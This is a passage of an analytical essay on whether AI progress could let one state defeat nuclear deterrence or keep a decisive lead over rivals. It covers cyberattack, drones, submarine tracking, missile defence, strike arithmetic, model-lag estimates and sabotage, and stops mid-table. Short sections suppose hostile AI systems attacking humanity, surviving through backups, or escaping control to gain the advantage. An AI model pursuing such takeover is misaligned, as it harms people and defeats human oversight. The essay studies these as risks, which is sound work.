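The history of cyberwar gives some reason to doubt that AI-developed cyberweapons could defeat a nuclear-armed power. Weisiger observes that no cyberattack has ever disabled an enemy's society as a whole, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use its full capabilities. But Sulmeyer argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that the main limit on such operations has been a shortage of human experts, which AI relieves. If Sulmeyer is right, future attacks could do more than past ones suggest.

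Nuclear forces are harder to hack than most targets. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons are not connected to any network and can work with 1950s technology. Fearon expects states that fear AI hackers to air-gap their command systems more rigorously, meaning that they disconnect them from outside networks. Weisiger thinks even advanced AI would have no reliable way around an air gap. This may be too confident, since around 2010 the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control computers were not on the internet. But Stuxnet only set back Iran's nuclear programme, and Fearon expects a cyberattack on a nuclear arsenal to have a similarly temporary effect. The attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

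An attacker could not rehearse a cyberattack on a rival's real nuclear command network, because the rival might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a nuclear war, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The attacker would have to practise on a model of the network, which could be only as accurate as the information from the attacker's spies. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their command systems. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that could launch a retaliatory strike automatically. A cyberattack would therefore probably delay retaliation rather than prevent it, and the delay would be useful only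 if the attacker could destroy the weapons by other means in the meantime.

### Mass-produced drones

Aschenbrenner expects millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage a rival's missiles. A smaller swarm might threaten every enemy leader with instant death. The idea depends on having so many cheap drones that a state could afford to lose most of them.

The attacker would need the factories to build such a swarm and a way to deliver it. A machine the size of a mouse can't carry much fuel or explosive, so a larger vehicle would have to bring it close to its target. It couldn't break open a silo, so it would have to sabotage something exposed, and it would be useless against a submarine on patrol. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a summary of the arguments on both sides, Oscar Delaney thinks such drones would be unlikely to disable every weapon and might leave dozens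 of warheads ready for retaliation.

A secret attack is also harder to hide when it uses many machines. Suppose an attacker sends a million drones across a border, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of being caught before the attack. On average, the defenders would find ten, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 22,000. They might not understand what they had found, but a foreign machine near a missile base would be reason enough to raise the alert.

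Killing a rival's leaders would not necessarily prevent retaliation, because a state that feared assassination could let more officers order a launch or build an automatic launch system like Perimeter. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to consider both, and warn that either would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Drones seem much more likely to win conventional battles, or to help locate mobile launchers, than to disarm a nuclear power by themselves.

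### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers

A missile submarine can hide because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels a long way through water, but the sea is full of other noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining weak signals, such as faint sounds, magnetic disturbances and surface wakes, which radar satellites can detect in some conditions. Pimpale suggests that satellites could find the submarines and underwater drones could then follow them.

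Better analysis can find a signal only if some sensor has recorded it. The attacker would therefore need many satellites and an enormous number of underwater drones with much more endurance than today's. Some of the drones would have to operate in waters the defender controls, where its navy could sabotage them. The defender could also use decoys that sound like submarines, or keep its real submarines close to home. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy navies. But a lake is far smaller than an ocean, so the submarines would be easier to find from space.

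Winter-Levy cites a forecast by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for retaliation for at least the next 20 years. A technology explosion might make that much less reassuring, since 20 years of progress would take only two at ten times the ordinary pace. But building and deploying sensors to find the submarines would take longer than designing them, and a rival could watch much of the work.

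The Cold War gives a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and the Soviet Union was slow to respond. So one fleet can become vulnerable while others stay hidden, and a defender may adapt too slowly. Even then, the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

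Russia and China both rely on mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry nuclear missiles. AI has a better chance of finding these trucks, because satellites and other sources already collect more data than human analysts can examine. It could also greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bombard around each suspected launcher. But the defender can respond cheaply, and without advanced AI, by driving the trucks faster, hiding them under netting, moving them under cloud cover or building dummies.

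AI may also help countries hide their weapons. Edward Geist of the research organisation RAND argues that it could become a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Geist also thinks that combining data from many sensors may be too hard for any computer, however advanced. Winter-Levy is less sure. Problems that are too hard to solve exactly can often be solved approximately, but an approximate answer here could miss a submarine armed with missiles.

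A breakthrough in tracking is the kind a defender is most likely to miss. The defender can see new satellites go up, but it can't easily tell when an attacker has become much better at analysing data from existing ones. It might keep relying on launchers that the attacker can already find.

### Missile defence

If missile defence were good enough, the attacker would not need to find every weapon. Aschenbrenner's example is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. Protecting all of the United States from intercontinental missiles would be much harder. They arrive within about half an hour at some 20 times the speed of sound, and they can release decoys that look like warheads. Missing a few would also be much worse, because even if the defenders intercepted 99% of 300 nuclear warheads, the other three could destroy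 three cities.

Cost has so far favoured the side that fires the missiles. Winter-Levy mentions proposals to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale measures the problem with a cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an additional weapon with the cost of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence loses the spending race. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, mostly by automating intellectual work. If interceptors cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building more interceptors becomes worthwhile.

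These figures aren't quite consistent. A tenfold reduction would cut the interceptor's price from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction. Even a tenfold reduction looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence, the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of their spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest goes on production, and without better robots, AI could make only part of that cheaper. However, producing far more interceptors would spread development costs over more units, and a rich enough state could accept an unfavourable cost ratio.

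Space-based interceptors have the further disadvantage that, at any moment, most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. According to the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, reliably destroying a single North Korean missile as it takes off would require more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit. At that ratio, 50,000 interceptors could stop about 30 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer missiles of faster types. That would be far too few to stop a full Russian attack, but it might be enough if the interceptors' owner had already destroyed most of the arsenal.

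The defender can also avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon thinks a desperate state might hide nuclear weapons abroad in advance. More extremely, Goldstein and Salib mention that a state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a large stockpile on its own territory. No interceptor could prevent that, but few people might believe the threat, since carrying it out would be suicidal.

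### Weapons nobody has imagined

Hendrycks and colleagues end their list of possible superweapons with "unknown unknowns", and Aschenbrenner suggests that a new scientific paradigm might allow a state to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely. Weapons of this kind are the only route that requires technology nobody can foresee. No one knows how they would work, so no one can list what they would need or design a countermeasure in advance.

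Fearon objects that if writers can give AI any ability that physics allows, every possible threat becomes credible and no policy makes sense. Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not send anything faster than light. It also could not predict which of two plans a general would choose by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the necessary information. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that people can reason about such limits. They suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

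Fearon's examples mostly show limits on prediction, and a sufficiently powerful weapon might not require much of it. If the weapon could reach both places where a submarine might be, choosing between them by coin toss would not protect the submarine. But any weapon would still have to affect the warheads through rock, steel or seawater, and reach nearly all of them before their owner could respond. A weapon based on a new principle might do this in a way no one was guarding against, just as nuclear fission overturned what a chemist in 1890 could reasonably have believed about explosives. Nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely this is. The attacker would also have to risk its own cities on a weapon it had never used against a real arsenal.

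Persuasion is the exception that worries Fearon most. If AI could reliably control what leaders or officers believed, air gaps and hidden submarines would not help, although Fearon doubts such control is possible. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on unaided people but much less well on leaders who use their own AI systems to check what they hear. If so, the outcome would depend partly on whether the weaker side had AI advisers it could trust.

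### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

None of these routes has to work perfectly by itself. If a first strike destroys 95% of a rival's warheads and missile defence intercepts 80% of the rest, together they stop 99%. If the rival has 300 warheads, an average of three still get through. If each warhead is stopped or gets through independently of the others, the chance that none gets through is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

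The table gives the chance of stopping every warhead for arsenals of different sizes.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | 50 warheads | 300 warheads | 1,500 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 5% | Less than one in a million |
| 99.9% | 95% | 74% | 22% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 97% | 86% |

To have a 95% chance of stopping all 300 warheads, the attacker could fail no more than about once in 5,850 attempts. Showing by tests alone that the failure rate was that low would take about 17,500 consecutive successful trials in conditions that matched the real attack. The defender could also simply build more warheads. If the attacker has a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead, increasing the arsenal from 300 to 600 reduces the chance of stopping them all from 74% to 55%.

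These calculations assume that failures are independent, and real ones often aren't. The warheads on a submarine, which can carry up to 200, survive or sink together. Suppose the 300 warheads are split evenly among three submarines, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each submarine before it fires. The chance of destroying all three is 97%, compared with 5% before. The average number of surviving warheads is still three, but a failure now leaves at least 100 instead of a handful. A defender that puts its warheads on fewer vehicles therefore makes complete disarmament more likely and a failed attempt far more destructive.

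A flaw shared by every weapon would change the odds even more. Suppose all 300 warheads depend on the same component, and the attacker has found a way to disable it that it thinks is 90% likely to work. The attacker then has a 90% chance of stopping every warhead, which is much better for it than a separate 99% chance of stopping each one. The average number of survivors still rises from three to 30, because all 300 warheads survive if the method fails.

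Technology beyond the defender's understanding would matter most here. Engineers who understood the flaw could replace the component, and those who only suspected a flaw could use several different designs. If the defender divided its warheads among three systems with nothing in common, and the attacker had a separate method with a 90% chance against each, the chance that all three attacks worked would fall to 73%. Winter-Levy notes that states already run their command systems on different frequencies and software, and still use some equipment that isn't digital. But variety protects a state only if the systems have nothing in common, and a flaw that depended on unknown physics might affect them all.

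The attacker's own AI systems could also share a flaw. If they mistook one type of decoy for a real launcher, they might make that mistake at every site. Their estimate of the chance of success could be wrong too. The Go program KataGo, for example, often put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost. People who didn't understand the weapon would have no independent way to check whether the 90% figure was right.

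### How certain would a leader need to be?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worth the risk. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attack itself. The attack pays if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, or in other words:

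V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If the cost of the attack is negligible, an attack with a 5% chance of success is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 19 times the damage from retaliation. With a 74% chance, victory has to be worth about a third of that damage, and with a 97% chance only about 3%. The formula simplifies by assuming either full retaliation or none. It also provides no way to estimate the probability of success, which is the harder problem. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the first state to build AGI will completely dominate the others, leaving them no credible second strike. Fearon argues that this assumption is probably wrong.

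How much damage is unacceptable is a political question. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought among nuclear strategists. The dominant view among academics is that destroying 90% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The other view, long reflected in American policy, is that losing two cities is enormously different from losing 20. AI that reduced retaliation from 300 warheads to five would therefore matter much more to some planners than to others, and might make their country's threats more credible even without an attack.

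Leaders might still refuse to act. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Acting on that information would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons in an operation nobody could test beforehand. Pimpale thinks more accurate weapons with smaller warheads could lower the death toll in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against using them. But this would not reduce the danger to the attacker's own cities if the strike failed.

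A false belief in AI's power could be dangerous too. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that nuclear powers that fear losing their arsenals will move towards hair-trigger alert and react to more ambiguous signs of attack. Fearon considers a carefully planned first strike unlikely but accepts that mutual fear could lead to war in a crisis. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, and lists the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence as the main reason China might not expect this. The estimate concerns what Chinese leaders will believe, so it is better evidence about the risk of panic than about whether a first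 strike would work.

### Which nuclear powers could adapt?

Much depends on whether the attacker's AI improves faster than the defender can change its forces. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive gradual progress, because the defender can make its submarines quieter, build more decoys and spread out its launchers. They are less sure it would survive an intelligence explosion that takes weeks or months, which could create a "window of vulnerability" before the defender responds. The attacker would also need time to test the new system, plan the operation and persuade its leaders, and it might not finish before the defender responded.

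Pimpale doubts that a defender without comparable AI could keep up. The defender might have to pay more for each new silo than the attacker paid to defeat it. It could also propose a treaty or try to sabotage the leader's AI projects, but Pimpale thinks the leader would have no incentive to sign and that sabotage would have to come early. The cost argument requires the attacker's costs to fall very far, and it doesn't apply to cheap defenses such as netting over a road.

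*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use it to protect its roughly 600 warheads, but that other nuclear powers are more vulnerable. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, so its economy and conventional forces might become obsolete. The smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, and depend more on other countries. The essay concludes that nuclear weapons give states without AI only temporary protection. The ranking seems reasonable, but this conclusion is less convincing. North Korea has resisted pressure from vastly richer countries for decades, and even greater wealth might not help those countries much.

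The stronger side could also try to weaken a nuclear rival gradually, without disarming it. It might win a series of small disputes, keeping each too minor to seem worth a nuclear war, while its economy pulled further ahead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* compares this to the arms race that helped exhaust the Soviet Union, but acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which demand will go too far. A leader may decide to fight even after accepting many earlier losses.

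### Governing a disarmed rival

Even a perfect first strike would not give the attacker control of the other country. The attacker might still face a large army, millions of hostile citizens and any biological or chemical weapons the government had kept in reserve. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale counts a state as having a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear weapons without suffering unacceptable damage, but Bostrom's definition requires complete world domination.

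A state with a reliable nuclear monopoly could threaten to use its weapons unless its rival surrendered, and the rival might well give in. But nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with countries that had no nuclear weapons. Weisiger therefore doubts that such a monopoly would let a state get its way in everyday disputes, and thinks obstacles to complete domination would remain. A state willing to carry out its threats would achieve more than the United States did in its limited wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, though it might be left ruling a devastated country.

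Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which makes a state almost certain to achieve its aims against any opponent, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it do so with negligible losses and risk. A state with only the first could defeat China but might still prefer to trade, if it decided that conquest would take too many resources away from its own growth or leave too great a risk to its cities.

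### If the attacker is an AI system

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening things the attacker values, and hostile AI systems might not value what a government does. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that AI systems could restore lost copies of themselves from backups. They might accept the destruction of 99% of their own side if the remaining 1% could rebuild without opposition. In the formula, D would be much smaller for them than for a government that cared about its citizens, so they might attack even if their chance of success were much lower.

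People would also find it harder to choose targets for retaliation, because the hostile systems might be running in data centres in or near people's own cities, or in countries that had nothing to do with the attack. Destroying those centres could still hurt the systems badly while they depended on people for electricity and new chips. Once the systems could supply these themselves, a nuclear threat would have much less effect, and they could leave most of the warheads intact as long as enough of their own machines survived.

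## Would one side stay ahead for long enough?

A side with better AI gains a military advantage only if its weapons are far enough ahead, and only while they stay ahead. Reaching superintelligence first does not guarantee either. As Delaney points out, the United States would not become supreme just by getting there a week before China. The advantage depends on the technology gap, which is how far apart the two sides are, measured in years of progress at the pace before AI sped up research.

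Suppose both sides follow the same path at the same speed, but one starts later. The follower is always where the leader was some months ago, so the gap is whatever the leader has achieved in those months:

technology gap = acceleration factor × calendar lead

In the Gulf War, the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Progress would have to run at 80 to 120 times the earlier pace for a three-month lead to open a gap that wide. At ten times the earlier pace, the leader would need a head start of two to three years.

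| Calendar lead | Gap at 2 times the pace | Gap at 10 times | Gap at 80 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 40 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 160 years |

These figures assume that the leader has moved at full pace throughout its lead. If progress is still speeding up, the gap is much smaller. Chan and colleagues projected a path for AI research in which the acceleration factor would rise from about 6 to 80 within three months. On that path, a follower three months behind would be about four years behind in technology, instead of 20, because the leader would have been moving well below full pace for most of that time.

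A gap also shrinks if progress slows. Once the leader has spent three months back at the ordinary pace, a rival three months behind has only three months of ordinary progress to make up. The leader therefore has to use a large gap during the explosion.

### Which acceleration counts?

The acceleration factor in the formula has to measure progress in weapons that soldiers can use. METR's estimate of about two applies to AI models at one company, on well-specified tasks. Even a factor of 80 in AI research would not put a military 20 years ahead if its engines and explosives improved at the old pace.

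Slow physical work reduces the gap less if designers can skip generations. If every new weapon takes a year to build but designers can keep improving the next one on a computer, the full gap still reaches the battlefield, a year late. If each generation has to build on lessons from making and testing the last, the physical work limits how fast weapons can improve. In the hypothetical weapons programme described earlier, AI did the thinking a hundred times faster, but the programme finished only 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, a three-month lead gives a technology gap of about five months, and a 20-year gap would require a lead of almost 12 years.

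The two sides may also speed up by different amounts. If the leader advances at ten times the ordinary pace while a rival without good AI stays at the ordinary pace, the gap grows by nine years of ordinary progress every year. Even if the two sides started level, the leader would be 20 years ahead after about two years and three months. A short lead is therefore most dangerous to a rival when it lets the leader automate research and the rival can't do the same.

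In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian also quotes Dario Amodei's argument that if democracies slow their AI development by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. The same limit applies to checking weapons. A side with a three-month lead would lose it halfway through the six-month review considered earlier.

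### How far behind are the followers now?

Outsiders cannot measure the gap between two secret weapons programmes, but several organisations measure how far open-weight AI models lag behind closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can download and run the model, while owners of closed models keep the weights private. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the lag is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

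Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer, measures how far behind closed models open ones are. He takes an open model's score on a fixed index and finds when a public closed model first scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the top open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. For most of the models Raschka studied, the lag at release was between two and six months.

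Government testers run their own evaluations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese models with earlier American ones, as in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute did the same for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models.

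| Source and date | Open-weight model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open models | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
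| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |

Hacking matters most here because a cyberweapon needs no factory. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models was six to ten months in 2025 and had since narrowed, but warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. A model that is six months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

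These estimates could understate the real lag. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and the questions may leak into its training data. On a public test of software engineering, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and the American model Claude Opus 4.8 at 87%. On a test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42% and 61%.

Part of the gap also goes unmeasured because some models are unreleased. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, for example, came from a model the public could not use. If the leader keeps each new model private for three months and the follower releases its models immediately, a measured lag of three months is really six. But Chinese developers may also hold back their best models, so the real gap could be smaller than that.

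One side can be far ahead of another that has the same model, because with ten times as many chips it can run ten times as many AI researchers. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, so most people who download it can't run it. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn it into AI computing power. Cheaper models partly make up for a shortage of chips. AISI estimates that a long hacking trial cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the older American models it roughly matched.

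### How a follower copies the leader

Ideas are the easiest thing to copy. A published paper, or an engineer who changes jobs, can save a rival months of experiments. Just knowing that a method works helps, because the rival can stop trying the alternatives.

A follower can also learn from the leader's model without knowing how it works. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many problems, records its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only the access any customer has.

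American officials think this explains much of China's progress. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models in this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues instead that Kimi K3 was so strong that distillation could have contributed relatively little, and that Chinese companies are very good at building models.

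Kimi K3's weaknesses give the officials some support. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was significantly worse at hacking than the latest American models, although its general scores were close to theirs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on another model's answers could do well on the kinds of question its developer asked that model, and poorly on long, difficult tasks the developer didn't record. But a shortage of chips for training on such tasks would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show how much Moonshot copied.

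If copying does matter, the leader can make it harder. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could widen China's lag to as much as nine months. If progress were ten times faster than usual, a nine-month lag would equal seven and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace.

A rival that stole a model's weights would gain its full ability at once. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale whose highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies generally reach only level two or three, and reaching level four or five would probably take them much longer than a few months.

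### Copying without understanding

A thief can copy a model's weights without understanding them, because a computer reproduces the file exactly. The copy will work as well as the original if the thief has enough chips and staff who can run it. Thieves can also copy cyberweapons without understanding them. The same is partly true of the irregular wireless chips described earlier, whose metal pattern a competitor could trace.

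Most machines are harder to copy. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East, and Stalin later ordered an exact copy. Soviet engineers understood how aircraft work and had all three complete bombers to study, but they needed nearly two years from the order to the first flight. One difficulty was that Soviet factories did not make aluminium sheet in American thicknesses. In a technology explosion at ten times the ordinary pace, a copy that took two years would be 20 years of ordinary progress behind when it flew. AI engineers could shorten the work, but they would still need a factory with the right materials.

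Copying a design without understanding it has other disadvantages. The copier inherits every hidden fault, including any that the owner planted in case of theft. It also has trouble adapting the design to its own materials or improving it, so it may have to keep stealing new versions as the leader improves the design.

Technology beyond human understanding could therefore lengthen a lead by slowing the spread of ideas, since an engineer who changes jobs can't explain to a new employer a principle that no person understands. But the lead could still shrink, because complete files would spread as easily as before, and the follower's own AI systems might work out the principle from them.

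### When a small lead grows

Automated research widens a lead through the feedback loop described earlier, and more chips strengthen that loop. Secrecy also helps the leader, because rivals have less to imitate if it stops publishing its methods and keeps its best models off the market.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated an economic version of this contest under many assumptions and found two typical outcomes. Either technology spreads fast enough for the follower to catch up, or the leader's feedback loops are strong enough that even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance.

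As a simplified example, suppose feedback widens the gap by 10% a month and imitation narrows it by 15%. The gap then shrinks by about 5% a month and halves in a little over a year. If better security cuts the effect of imitation to 5%, the gap grows by about 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months. A moderate change in secrecy can therefore determine whether the same initial lead grows or shrinks.

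The leader doesn't need AI that improves itself to stay ahead. A company whose AI has more users collects more data to train the next version, and its profits pay for more data centres. RAND also found that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later. But RAND's simulation covers economies, and a richer country does not automatically have better weapons ready to use.

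### Is a large enough lead unlikely?

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a lead large enough for a decisive strategic advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country with level-30 AI might dominate a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. No single step is decisive, so the leader has to get many levels ahead and stay there.

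They give several reasons why it would be hard for one side to stay ahead for long enough. Larger training runs bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Rivals can distil or steal the leader's models, or sabotage its projects. Military strength may also depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics is progressing too slowly to produce them quickly.

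The argument about levels is sound, but the number of levels in a given lead depends on the speed of progress. A three-month lead amounts to three levels if progress runs at one level a month, and fifteen if it runs at one every six days. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better algorithms could let AI systems advance quickly despite diminishing returns to data and computing power.

Speed also weakens the argument about theft. Suppose a spy steals the leader's newest model and the follower needs a month to get it running. If the leader is advancing at twice the ordinary pace, the follower is then two months of ordinary progress behind. At ten times the pace it is ten months behind, and at 80 times almost seven years. To keep up, the follower would need continuous access to the leader's systems and enough chips to use what it found.

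Their main reply to the possibility of an intelligence explosion is that very fast progress makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country has a decisive strategic advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't show that the gap would stay small. An AI system that escaped control might have the advantage instead. Its lead over the best AI that people could still trust would then be the one that mattered. If that trusted AI were six months older and progress were ten times as fast as usual, the formula would give a gap equal to five years of ordinary progress.

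Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude only that the expected benefits of racing are somewhat lower than advocates think. Current lags support this conclusion if progress becomes two or even ten times faster, since a three-month lead would then equal six months to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. They have much less reason for confidence if research becomes 80 times faster and weapons keep up with it.

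### Sabotage before the lead matures

A state that expects to lose everything if a rival gets ahead could act before that happens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. If every state expects this response, all of them should be deterred from making such a bid.

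Delaney estimates how likely this is with the United States as leader and China as saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects, and if it attacked, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics delay AI by at least six months.

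That figure looks too low by Delaney's own definitions. He counts China as having attacked only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so the first two steps alone imply a 42% chance of such a delay, whether or not the United States then backs down. All three inputs are personal judgements, so neither number deserves much weight.

A six-month delay would be twice the three-month lead in Raschka's figures, so China could overtake the United States if it kept developing its own AI in the meantime. But Delaney thinks that racing ahead while sabotaging the leader would probably provoke the United States to escalate, and that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects.

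Sabotage is most likely if the leader's AI improves over months or years. If it improves more slowly, China may expect to catch up by copying and so have little reason to risk a war. If it improves within weeks, China may not notice until it is too late to stop it.

Researchers at RAND think MAIM's threat to strike first would make war more likely. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) set out their objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates the main ones in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that spies could not report a rival's progress reliably enough to justify a war, and that there is no clear threshold for attacking. They expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of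 AI terror". Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of striking first.

Observing a rival's progress is particularly difficult, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues. Satellites can spot a new data centre but not a better algorithm. *Against racing to AGI* points out that improved algorithms and chips could eventually let developers do without giant data centres, so sabotage could slow progress for a while but not stop it. If companies also learned to block hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would still threaten them.

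Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely anyway and that governments should try to make them more stable. Delaney adds that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

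The RAND objection about hundreds of targets is strong against a plan to stop a rival's AI altogether, but weaker against a plan to delay it, because a delay of a few months could erase the lead. Delaney notes that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places. China could also claim to have planted a hidden fault in American models. The United States would struggle to disprove this if nobody could explain how the models worked, and might hesitate to use them in its weapons.

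Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and spread out and harden their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. These measures would reduce the temptation to strike first but also protect a leader that was pulling away. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. If progress instead reached 80 times its earlier pace, a rival that had given up sabotage would have to catch up by other means within weeks.

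## What observations would count for or against the claim?

Many of the disagreements over speed, opacity, superiority and lead are about quantities that people could measure but mostly haven't. The most useful measurements are those on which believers and sceptics predict different results. In each row of this table, a "believer" accepts that row's premise but may reject the other three.

| Premise | What to measure | Believers expect | Sceptics expect | Who collects it |
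|---|---|---|---|---|
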